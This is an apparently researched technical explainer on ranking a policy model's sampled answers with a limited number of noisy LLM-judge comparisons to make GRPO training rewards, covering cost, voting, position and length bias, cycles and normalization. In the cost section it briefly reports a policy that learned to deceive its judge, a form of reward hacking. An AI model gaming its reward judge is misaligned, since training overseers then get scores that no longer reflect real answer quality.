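# Ranking Answers with a Limited Number of Noisy Judge Comparisons to Produce Training Rewards

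## How does a judge's comparison become a reward, and what does comparing every pair cost?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it produce answers, giving each answer a number (the reward), and adjusting the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. This is simplest when a program can check the answer, as with an arithmetic problem or code that has to pass tests. No program can check whether a travel plan, a short story or a research report is good, so developers use a judge, usually a second language model, to evaluate the answers.

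A judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two. Many teams now prefer comparisons, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and each pair takes at least one query to the judge (a judge call). Training systems therefore often compare only some of the pairs, chosen using methods from sports tournaments, statistical ranking and dueling bandits (a branch of decision theory about learning from pairwise contests). This shortcut is useful only if the model ends up about as good as one trained on every pair and gains no new ways to raise its reward without improving its answers.

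### One step of training

The usual name for the model in training is the policy. At each step the policy samples $n$ answers to the same prompt, often eight, and these answers form a rollout group. The judge evaluates them, and each answer ends up with a reward $r_i$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm behind most of this work, then turns the rewards into advantages:

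$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

An answer above its group's average has a positive advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. An answer below the average has a negative advantage, so its tokens become less likely. GRPO also limits how far one step can go by tracking the ratio between a token's new and old probability. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, set the limits at 0.8 and 1.3 when training its judges with GRPO.

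Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If a lenient judge adds two points to all eight answers, no advantage changes. If it gives all eight the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why scores bunch together

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and returns a number, such as a whole number from 0 to 9 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. This takes only $n$ judge calls for $n$ answers. It becomes a problem when the policy gets good, because its answers to a given prompt become similar and their scores fall within a narrow range.

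In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe meeting this problem at Alibaba while training models to plan trips and write research reports. The scores within a group could all lie between about 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale that ends at 1. To check how much of this spread was noise, they had the judge repeatedly score each answer to one example query. A single answer's scores varied about as much between repetitions as scores varied between different answers. Much of what GRPO would treat as a difference in quality on that query was therefore chance. The test doesn't show how common the problem is, because it covered only one query.

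Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small gap in rewards count as much as a large one. Suppose four answers score 0.85 and four score 0.86. The mean is 0.855, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had scored 0 and four had scored 1. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this effect in image generators trained with the same algorithm and calls it "illusory advantage". The gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small gaps are magnified when the rewards are tightly clustered. With one scoring model, rewards kept rising during training while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. The division does harm only if the small gaps come from noise or a quirk of the judge, because training then reinforces the noise or quirk as strongly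 as it would a real difference in quality.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, argue that checklists of criteria (rubrics) can make things worse. A policy soon learns to satisfy the easy, stylistic items, so every answer gets nearly full marks on them and they no longer distinguish one answer from another. Performance on harder matters, such as the use of evidence, lags behind.

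### Does comparing help?

A judge can compare two answers without a stable scoring scale. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the usual rationale that people and language models find it easier to decide reliably which of two answers is better than to rate one answer from 1 to 10.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge, GPT-5, first scored every answer from 0 to 100 and then compared the same pairs directly, with ties allowed. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied on score, compared with 3.9% under direct comparison. The judge could often tell apart answers to which it had given the same score. When it directly compared the 3,662 pairs that had tied on score although the reference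 labels favoured one answer, it gave a decision on 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy.

That result concerns picking the better of two finished answers; Landesberg trained no policy. The pairs were also easier to judge than those in a rollout group, since many contained answers from different models or system prompts, and 500 included a deliberately bad answer. In a smaller test, where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers, comparison did worse than plain scoring. The test measured how much better the judge's choice was than a random pick, as a share of the gain from perfect selection. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, comparison captured 68.6% of that gain and scoring captured 79.8%. With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, the figures were 12.3% and 26.2%. These samples are small, but they are reason enough not to assume that comparison is always better.

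A more recent experiment again favours comparison. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) had two Gemini 3.5 Flash models judge written descriptions of flights by a simulated moon lander, for which the simulator supplies the true result. Scores from 0 to 10 tied on about half of the pairs. With ties counted as half right, scoring was correct 57% of the time for the weaker judge and 55% for the stronger one, while direct comparison was correct 65% and 66% of the time. The stronger judge scored less accurately because it favoured extreme scores, giving 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a nine and 274 a zero.

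Liu and colleagues get finer scores by rewarding the policy with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each, instead of the single number that the judge prints. Two answers that would both have received a 7 can then differ by a fraction of a point, so some of the objections to scoring apply only to rounded scores.

Comparison has its own weakness when answers are equally good, because a judge forced to choose still picks a winner and GRPO will train on that choice. In Yu's experiment, every format was close to guessing when two flights had nearly the same result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked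 winners when they had to choose, and on many questions the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

### Eight answers and an imperfect judge

The simplest way to turn verdicts into rewards is the win rate. Every answer meets every other answer (all-pairs comparison, or round-robin), and its reward is the share of those comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

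The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the answer wins and 0 if it loses. Counting pairwise wins is an old voting rule called the Copeland method. The group's mean reward is always one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The mean therefore does not show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

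The running example has eight answers to one prompt, such as a request for a three-day itinerary, labeled A to H from best to worst. The judge picks the better of any two answers 80% of the time, and its errors on different pairs are independent. The table gives each answer's win rate and advantage under a perfect judge, and its average win rate under the 80% judge.

| Answer | Win rate, perfect judge | Advantage, perfect judge | Average win rate, 80% judge |
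|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +1.53 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.86 | +1.09 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.71 | +0.65 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.57 | +0.22 | 0.54 |
| E | 0.43 | −0.22 | 0.46 |
| F | 0.29 | −0.65 | 0.37 |
| G | 0.14 | −1.09 | 0.29 |
| H | 0.00 | −1.53 | 0.20 |

The average win rates are in the right order, but a training step uses only one set of verdicts. On average, between five and six of the 28 verdicts will be wrong. Each answer is compared only seven times, so its win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.15, while the average win rates of neighbouring answers differ by only 0.09. As a result, A finishes above B 54% of the time, ties with it 22% of the time and finishes below it 24% of the time. The single verdict on A against B is more reliable, because comparisons with the other six answers add noise to both win rates and, in this simple model, no information about which of the two is better. H finishes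 above A in fewer than one group in 200. Even a complete round-robin with this judge is therefore good at separating good answers from bad ones but poor at ordering close neighbours.

An accuracy of 80% is realistic. GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on 81.1% of Landesberg's pairs when it compared them directly. In the Meta and Yale study, an untuned Qwen3-8B judge agreed with a much larger reference model 79.8% of the time when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning with reasoning raised that to 94.8%. The example's constant accuracy is unrealistic, however. Landesberg found that accuracy rose from 66.3% on small differences in quality to 94.1% on large ones, so a real judge would do better than 80% on A against H and worse on A against B.

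### The cost of all pairs

Comparing every pair among $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ judge calls. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so many systems ask about each pair twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of calls.

| Answers in the group | Calls to score each answer | Calls for all pairs, one order | Calls for all pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
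| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

When the judge sees each pair in both orders, each answer takes part in $2(n-1)$ comparisons, or 14 in the running example. The training recipe in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) averages each answer's results over all of them. Ou and colleagues sample only four answers per prompt but collect four judgments on each of the six pairs, two in each order. That takes 24 judgments, whereas scoring each answer separately would take four. Zhang and colleagues consider comparing every pair intractable for training with large groups, so they use knockout tournaments.

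A run of 1,000 training steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, would need 128,000 judge calls to score each answer once, 448,000 to compare every pair in one order, and 896,000 to compare every pair in both orders.

Liu and colleagues report that, with groups of eight, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. This is consistent with the number of judge calls, which would rise by a factor of 3.5 if each pair were judged in one order, or 7 if judged in both. Their pointwise runs with reasoning judges took about 120 hours for 1,200 steps on eight machines with eight A100 processors each, half for the policy and half for the judge. At six times that, a pairwise run of the same length would take about a month, and the team ran no larger pairwise experiments for this reason. The policy they did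 train with a pairwise judge learned, among other things, to deceive the judge.

Yang and colleagues measured an even larger gap on long research reports, also with eight answers per prompt. Training took 11.48 hours with scoring and 88.59 hours with all-pairs comparison, which is 7.7 times as long for 3.5 times as many judge calls. This is probably partly because the judge has to process two long reports in each comparison instead of one.

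The extra hours improved results at first. After one pass through the training data, the all-pairs policy scored 46.25 on a benchmark of research reports, while policies trained with five variants of scoring averaged 38.98 and the best of them reached 42.79. By the second checkpoint, late in the next pass, one scoring variant had caught up, with 50.71 against 50.57 for all-pairs comparison, which took 3.5 times as many judge calls. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.14-point gap means little.

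## What errors does a judge make, and which of them can more judge calls remove?

A training system can use extra judge calls to compare new pairs of answers or to repeat earlier comparisons. Repeating a comparison removes only random noise, where the judge's verdict on the same pair changes from one call to the next. It does not remove a persistent error, where the judge returns the same wrong verdict every time. It also does not remove a systematic bias, which pushes many verdicts the same way, for example toward the longer answer or the one that comes first in the prompt.

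### What a majority vote can do

Suppose each call picks the better of two answers with probability $p$, independently of the other calls. The majority of an odd number $m$ of calls is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$$

If the judge is right 70% of the time, three calls are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With five calls, it is right 84% of the time.

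| Accuracy of one call | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

In the running example, taking three votes per pair instead of one reduces the number of wrong verdicts from between five and six to about three, and increases the number of calls from 28 to 84. Nine votes per pair leave about one wrong verdict in every two groups and require 252 calls. Close pairs need many more votes. If the judge is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 160 votes for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

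The table's first row shows that voting makes the wrong verdict more likely on a pair that the judge usually gets wrong. A judge's average accuracy can hide such pairs. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%. Three votes raise the average to 81.5%, but five give only 81.1%, and the average approaches 80% as more votes are added, because the judge is usually right on 80% of the pairs.

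Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, where models checked research reports and coding transcripts against single criteria. Voting improved overall accuracy, with diminishing returns. Extra votes helped on the 80.2% of items where a single call was usually right, but made the wrong verdict more likely on the other 19.8%. These were yes-or-no checks on one output, so the proportions may differ for comparisons.

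### Errors that come back

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, analyze the extreme case of persistent error, in which asking about a pair again always returns the same verdict. An algorithm may ask about every pair of $n$ items, and each verdict is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$, with independent errors on different pairs. Their example is a soccer league ranking its teams from one match per pair.

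With only one verdict per pair, no algorithm can recover the true order of many items, because the only direct evidence about two neighbours is a verdict that may be wrong. If all verdicts are equally reliable, the most likely order is the one that contradicts the fewest of them. Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, this order puts no item further from its true place than a constant times $\log n$. The constants in the proof are too large to guarantee anything for eight answers. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that if repeated calls make independent errors, an algorithm can recover the whole order with high probability by repeating each comparison about $\log n$ times.

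A language-model judge falls somewhere between these cases, and its accuracy on single calls does not show where. If the 80% judge's errors are all persistent, voting corrects none of them. To find out how many errors voting corrects, a developer has to run the judge several times on the same pairs and compare the majority verdicts with trusted labels.

Switching to a different judge often doesn't solve this, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. If judges were independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine would be right 90% of the time, while a majority vote of three, which is still more than 2.2, would be right only 78% of the time.

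*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested more directly whether judges share errors. Three language-model judges ruled on 84 cases that a decision model, Decider Choice, had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 were expected. The overlap may be smaller on ordinary errors, since these cases were selected for confidence. Some of the errors may also not be the judges' fault. The study suggests, as one explanation, that the criterion's text points clearly to one answer and the human label departs from it.

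### Position bias

A developer can measure position bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders. A judge without the bias then picks the first position half of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran this test on 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.002 away from one half, while Qwen3 8B was 0.192 away, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less position bias than small ones, but still had some. The study had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all be less than 0.05 away from one half, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 0.038.

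The direction of position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority of GPT-4o-mini's repeated verdicts favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When the same model judged text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second summary in 273 of the 329 cases affected by position and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases, favouring the second summary in 794 and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, and its bias was much weaker. A correction measured on one task could therefore increase the bias on another.

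The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This makes rollout groups a hard case, because a policy's answers to the same prompt are often close. As a remedy, the survey describes rewarding the judge, during its own training, for giving the same verdict in both orders, which adds no judge calls during policy training.

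Repeating a comparison in a fixed order does not remove position bias. Suppose an answer wins with probability $q$ when position has no effect, and that being shown first raises this probability by $b$ while being shown second lowers it by $b$. With $q=0.6$ and $b=0.15$, the better answer wins 75% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second. If it is always shown second, a majority of nine independent votes picks it only 38% of the time.

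With order swapping, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and we average the two verdicts or call the pair a tie if they disagree. The average is right in expectation, because $(q+b)$ and $(q-b)$ average to $q$, but the number of calls doubles. Choosing the order at random for each call is also right in expectation and needs no extra calls, but the bias still adds noise to each verdict.

When both methods use two calls per pair, swapping is slightly more precise in this example. The averaged verdict has a variance of 0.109 with swapping and 0.120 with random order. The advantage grows with the bias. If $q=0.5$ and $b=0.4$, the variances are 0.045 and 0.125, although such a judge's verdicts contain little information about quality with either method.

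*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared swapping, which averages verdicts from both answer orders, with choosing one order at random, using answers from different chatbots. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, swapping produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent rankings than random order. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more, because averaging the two orders often left a verdict close to one half. The comparison somewhat favours swapping, which used two calls in each order, while random order used a single call.

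Randomizing the answer order may be good enough for training, where the errors average out over many groups. Yu proves that if the order does not depend on the answers, position bias makes the policy update noisier but does not change its expected direction. In the moon-landing simulation, a position bias that flipped about a quarter of the labels lowered the final score only from 262 to 250. The proof does not apply to adaptive methods that always put the current leader first, because position is then no longer independent of quality.

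### Length

Neither swapping the order of the answers nor randomizing it removes a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is longer in both positions. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found only a mild preference, with the longer of two responses winning 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons derived from a judge's rankings. Some of the longer responses may have been better, so this figure may overstate the bias.

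Correcting a single bias in the judge can improve a ranking far more than adding comparisons. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and checked the rankings against people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Comparing every chatbot with one fixed opponent gave a rank correlation of 81.4%, and comparing all pairs raised it to 85.4%. A statistical correction for length raised the fixed-opponent figure to 95.0%, and all pairs with the correction reached 96.4%.

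### The Bradley-Terry model and its assumptions

Most methods for turning verdicts into a ranking start from the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $s_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference in their strengths. A difference of 1.39 gives the stronger answer an 80% chance of winning. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A is 2.77 ahead of C and must beat C 94% of the time. The strengths can be estimated from the verdicts, even when the judge hasn't compared every pair.

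The model can also include position bias. *DIAL* (2026) adds a term for display order, so the chance that $i$ beats $j$ when $i$ comes first depends on $s_i-s_j+\beta$. It estimates $\beta$ from the data along with the strengths. A system then does not need to compare every pair in both orders, but it needs enough comparisons to estimate $\beta$ for that judge and task.

Some ranking methods assume less than Bradley-Terry. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only that if $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, each at least half of the time, then $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every Bradley-Terry model meets this condition, but so do other models. In the running example, the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time for every pair, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but violates Bradley-Terry, because A beats C 80% of the time instead of the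 94% that Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two pairs.

### Which answer is best?

Voting theory has several definitions of the best answer. A Condorcet winner beats every other answer more than half of the time. The Copeland score counts how many opponents an answer beats more than half of the time, and the Borda score is the answer's average probability of beating an opponent. With a single verdict per pair, Copeland and Borda scores give the same ranking as the win rate. Their rankings can differ when the scores are computed from the probabilities behind the verdicts.

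Under strong stochastic transitivity, the definitions don't contradict each other. Without it, even the winner can depend on the definition. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score, 0.70 compared with 0.55 for A.

There may be no Condorcet winner in a cycle, for example when X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X.

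| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.675 |
| Y | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 1 | 0.350 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.40 | – | 1 | 0.475 |

Copeland scores give a three-way tie. Borda scores rank X first, then Z, then Y, although Y beats Z more often than not. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair gives the same order as Borda. If a GRPO group consisted of these three answers, and one verdict per pair reproduced the cycle, every answer would have a win rate of one half, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

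### How often judges produce cycles

Noise alone produces cycles, even when the judge's underlying probabilities are transitive. If every verdict is right with probability $p$, a share $p(1-p)$ of triples of answers will be cyclic. The 80% judge therefore produces cycles in 16% of triples, or about nine of the 56 triples in a group of eight answers. Three votes per pair reduce the number of cyclic triples to about five, and nine votes reduce it to about one. A judge that picks at random produces cycles in 25% of triples.

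Xu and colleagues measured how often two models from 2023 produced cyclic triples. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 4% of triples were cyclic when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability, and 8.5% when their abilities were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was always between 21% and 23%, close to that of random verdicts. Position influenced more than 96% of its triples, and GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles more often where position affected its verdicts. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles occurred even when all its verdicts were the same in both orders, so position bias was not the only cause.

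*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes later studies, which similarly found that cycles are common, depend on the model and the task, and increase with weaker judges and more closely matched items. Newer models still produce them. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because its test leaves out triples where the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle.

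*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a cycle, not the share of triples that are cyclic. Each question had seven answers, and a pair counted as a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order in which the two answers were shown. Such ties can link many answers into one large cycle. The figure still suggests that in a group of about the usual size, most answers can be part of some inconsistency even if most triples are consistent.

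Making a judge more consistent does not necessarily make it much more accurate. Yu, Liu and colleagues removed the verdicts that caused cycles from a judge's training data. The share of answers caught in cycles fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist slightly reduced cycles, step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

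More calls do not remove every cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices may mix several orderings, each internally consistent. Suppose a judge ranks three answers by evidence on a third of its calls (X, Y, Z), by clarity on another third (Y, Z, X) and by brevity on the rest (Z, X, Y). Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. Repeating the calls makes the majority results more likely to show this cycle. The sensible response is to tell the judge which criterion matters most.

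### Where to spend repeated calls

Where the error really is noise, some answers need more calls than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, work this out for pointwise scores. Each of $K$ answers has a true score $s_i$, and each call returns that score plus noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. After $n_i$ calls, the average has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. To keep the largest error small, their method always makes the next call on the answer for which $\sigma_i^2/n_i$ is greatest. Each answer ends up with a share of the budget $B$ proportional to its variance, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest error is at most of the order

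$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i^2}{B}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

For instance, suppose we divide 40 judge calls among eight answers, and the variance of a single call is 1 for two of the answers and 0.1 for the other six. With five calls per answer, the averages for the two noisy answers each have a standard error of 0.45. Giving those two answers 14 calls each and the others two each lowers the largest standard error to 0.27.

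The variances are unknown in practice, so the full method first scores every answer the same number of times. It then applies the same rule with a cautious upper estimate of each variance, which worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor.

Saha and colleagues report results only from HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated responses, although their abstract also names Summarize-From-Feedback. They had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rate each of 1,000 responses 30 times on each of four qualities, then simulated judge calls by drawing from these ratings. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 with equal allocation and 0.265 with the adaptive method. After 100,000 calls, the largest error with equal allocation was still 0.291.

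Saha and colleagues say that the method roughly halves the number of calls. It did so in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In those four, its error after 50,000 calls was below that of equal allocation after 100,000. It saved less in the other four. The method also needed a warm-up of about 20 calls per answer, whereas ordinary pointwise scoring uses one, so it is better suited to evaluating a fixed set of answers than to a single training step.

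*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to judges with different prices and reliabilities. If judge $j$ costs $c_j$ per call and its scores for answer $k$ have variance $\sigma_{k,j}^2$, all the money for that answer should go to the judge with the lowest $c_j\sigma_{k,j}^2$. A judge that costs four times as much as another is worth using only if its variance is less than a quarter as large. The paper's algorithm first estimates the variances, then divides the remaining budget. With a large budget, its error bound approaches that of a method given the variances in advance.

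In Lee and colleagues' HelpSteer2 test, their method beat equal allocation, but all three judges had the same price, so the test did not cover the trade-off between price and reliability on real judgments. The error also levelled off above zero, which they suggest may be because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores they were meant to estimate.

Both methods concern scores and are limited by their assumption that the noise is unbiased. If a judge gives the same wrong score every time, the variance is zero, so the methods treat that score as settled and allocate as few calls to it as possible. For comparisons, the same approach would allocate most calls to near ties, because a verdict's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p=0.5$.

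*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reliability factor $\gamma_k$ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance of winning depends on $\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths of the two competitors. A judge with a factor near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the ranking. In the paper's simulations, a standard model that treated all judges alike gave biased estimates, and as comparisons accumulated, its 95% confidence intervals shrank around those estimates and contained the true strengths less and less often. The added factor corrects for differences between judges, but a bias that all the judges share would remain, because the factor measures only how sharply a judge separates answers along the estimated ranking, which may itself be wrong.

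## How accurate must a ranking be for a policy update to work?

A policy update can work with an inexact ranking. Training averages over thousands of groups, so random mistakes largely cancel out as long as better answers get higher rewards on average. Mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer do not cancel out. Finding only the best answer is not enough, because the update uses the advantages of all eight answers.

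Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared training a policy on noisy verdicts with using them to pick an answer. The policy was a one-billion-parameter model doing school arithmetic, and the checker gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. Two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from an error-free checker. Using the same checker to pick one answer out of 32 kept only 57% of the possible gain. With 30% errors, picking kept 14%, while two training runs, measured on a different set of questions, kept 61% and 83%. The policy learns from many answers rather than depending on a single pick.

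### What random errors do to win rates

Let $w_i$ be the win rate that answer $i$ would have under a perfect judge, and suppose that every comparison goes wrong with probability $e$. The answer keeps a deserved win with probability $1-e$ and gains an undeserved one with probability $e$, so its expected win rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i]=(1-e)\,w_i+e\,(1-w_i)=e+(1-2e)\,w_i$$

Judge errors multiply every expected difference in win rate between two answers by $1-2e$. With the 80% judge, $e=0.2$ and the factor is 0.6, so the average win rates in the running example range only from 0.20 to 0.80. The order stays the same for any $e$ below one half. At one half, all expected win rates are equal, and above it the order reverses.

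Yu proves that the expected update still favours better answers if the judge's error rate falls as the gap in quality between two answers grows, as it does with real judges. Comparisons between answers of clearly different quality then keep almost their full weight.

### Which comparisons can a scheme skip?

The formula also holds if the judge compares each answer with only some of the others, provided they are chosen at random. Comparing each of the eight answers with three random opponents takes 12 judge calls instead of 28 and doesn't change the expected win rates. But it does add noise. With the 80% judge, the standard deviation of a win rate rises from 0.15 to between 0.23 and 0.27.

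That extra noise can matter. On a simulated running robot, Yu compared each attempt with one random opponent at every time step, using about 15% of all possible comparisons. The policy reached 81% of the result it achieved with all comparisons. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the comparisons and reached 99%. On the easier moon-landing task, both methods reached at least 98%.

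Choosing pairs based on earlier results generally distorts win rates, even with a perfect judge. Suppose the judge compares four answers, A, B, C and D from best to worst, in two rounds. The first round pairs them at random, and the second pairs the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. B and C then always finish with one win and one loss each, even though B is better.

| Answer | All pairs (6 calls) | Two random opponents, on average (4 calls) | Winners meet winners (4 calls) |
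|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adaptive pairing helps here because it always puts A alone at the top, while random pairing gives B two wins in a third of groups. Adaptive pairing reduces random error but adds a bias that averaging over more groups does not remove.

Extra comparisons between the leaders can even reverse the order of win rates. Suppose a perfect judge compares every pair of the eight answers, and the system then compares the top two, A and B, four more times. B loses all four, so it has six wins from eleven comparisons. Its win rate of 0.55 is now lower than the 0.57 of D, the fourth-best answer. An adaptive scheme therefore needs a reward that accounts for the strength of each answer's opponents, such as a fitted Bradley-Terry strength, instead of the raw win rate.

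### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's normalization would remove both the shift $e$ and the factor $1-2e$ if it were applied to the expected win rates, and Hou argues that it removes them exactly. But GRPO normalizes the actual rewards of one group at a time, so equal expected rewards need not give equal expected advantages, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*.

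In the running example, dividing by the standard deviation restores only part of the scale, because noise enlarges the standard deviation. Under the 80% judge, about 37% of the variance in a group's win rates is noise. A's average advantage is about 1.2, compared with 1.53 under a perfect judge and 0.92 if GRPO divided by the perfect judge's standard deviation instead.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the win rates does the most harm when the answers are equally good. If the judge has to choose a winner and picks at random, the standard deviation is about 0.19, and dividing by it produces an update as large as one from eight clearly different answers. Each answer has a 23% chance of winning at least five of its seven comparisons, and five wins give it an advantage of about +1.1. Whenever forced verdicts contain no cycles, win rates run from 0 to 1, even if the answers are equally good.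 The wide spread that Wang and colleagues count as a benefit is therefore not evidence that the answers differ in quality.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains recommenders on the choices of several people, describes a worst case for averaged votes. The reward can be the share of people who named an item, and training divides the advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If one of 40 people named an item and nobody named the others in the group, that item gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One run with this setup, on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, diverged after about 850 steps. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead avoided the problem.

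Another option is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. In the running example, the rewards from a coin-flipping judge would then have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfect ranking, so noise would still produce an update, but a smaller one. Leaving out the division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, dividing gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

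### Rewarding the whole ranking or only the winner

A reward scheme can give each place in the ranking its own reward, or give the top answer 1 and every other answer 0. The table shows the advantages under a perfect judge. Its last column gives the chance that one round-robin with the 80% judge puts an answer on the wrong side of the group mean.

| Answer | Full-rank advantage | Winner-only advantage | Wrong sign, full rank, 80% judge |
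|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.53 | +2.65 | 3% |
| B | +1.09 | −0.38 | 8% |
| C | +0.65 | −0.38 | 19% |
| D | +0.22 | −0.38 | 37% |
| E | −0.22 | −0.38 | 37% |
| F | −0.65 | −0.38 | 19% |
| G | −1.09 | −0.38 | 8% |
| H | −1.53 | −0.38 | 3% |

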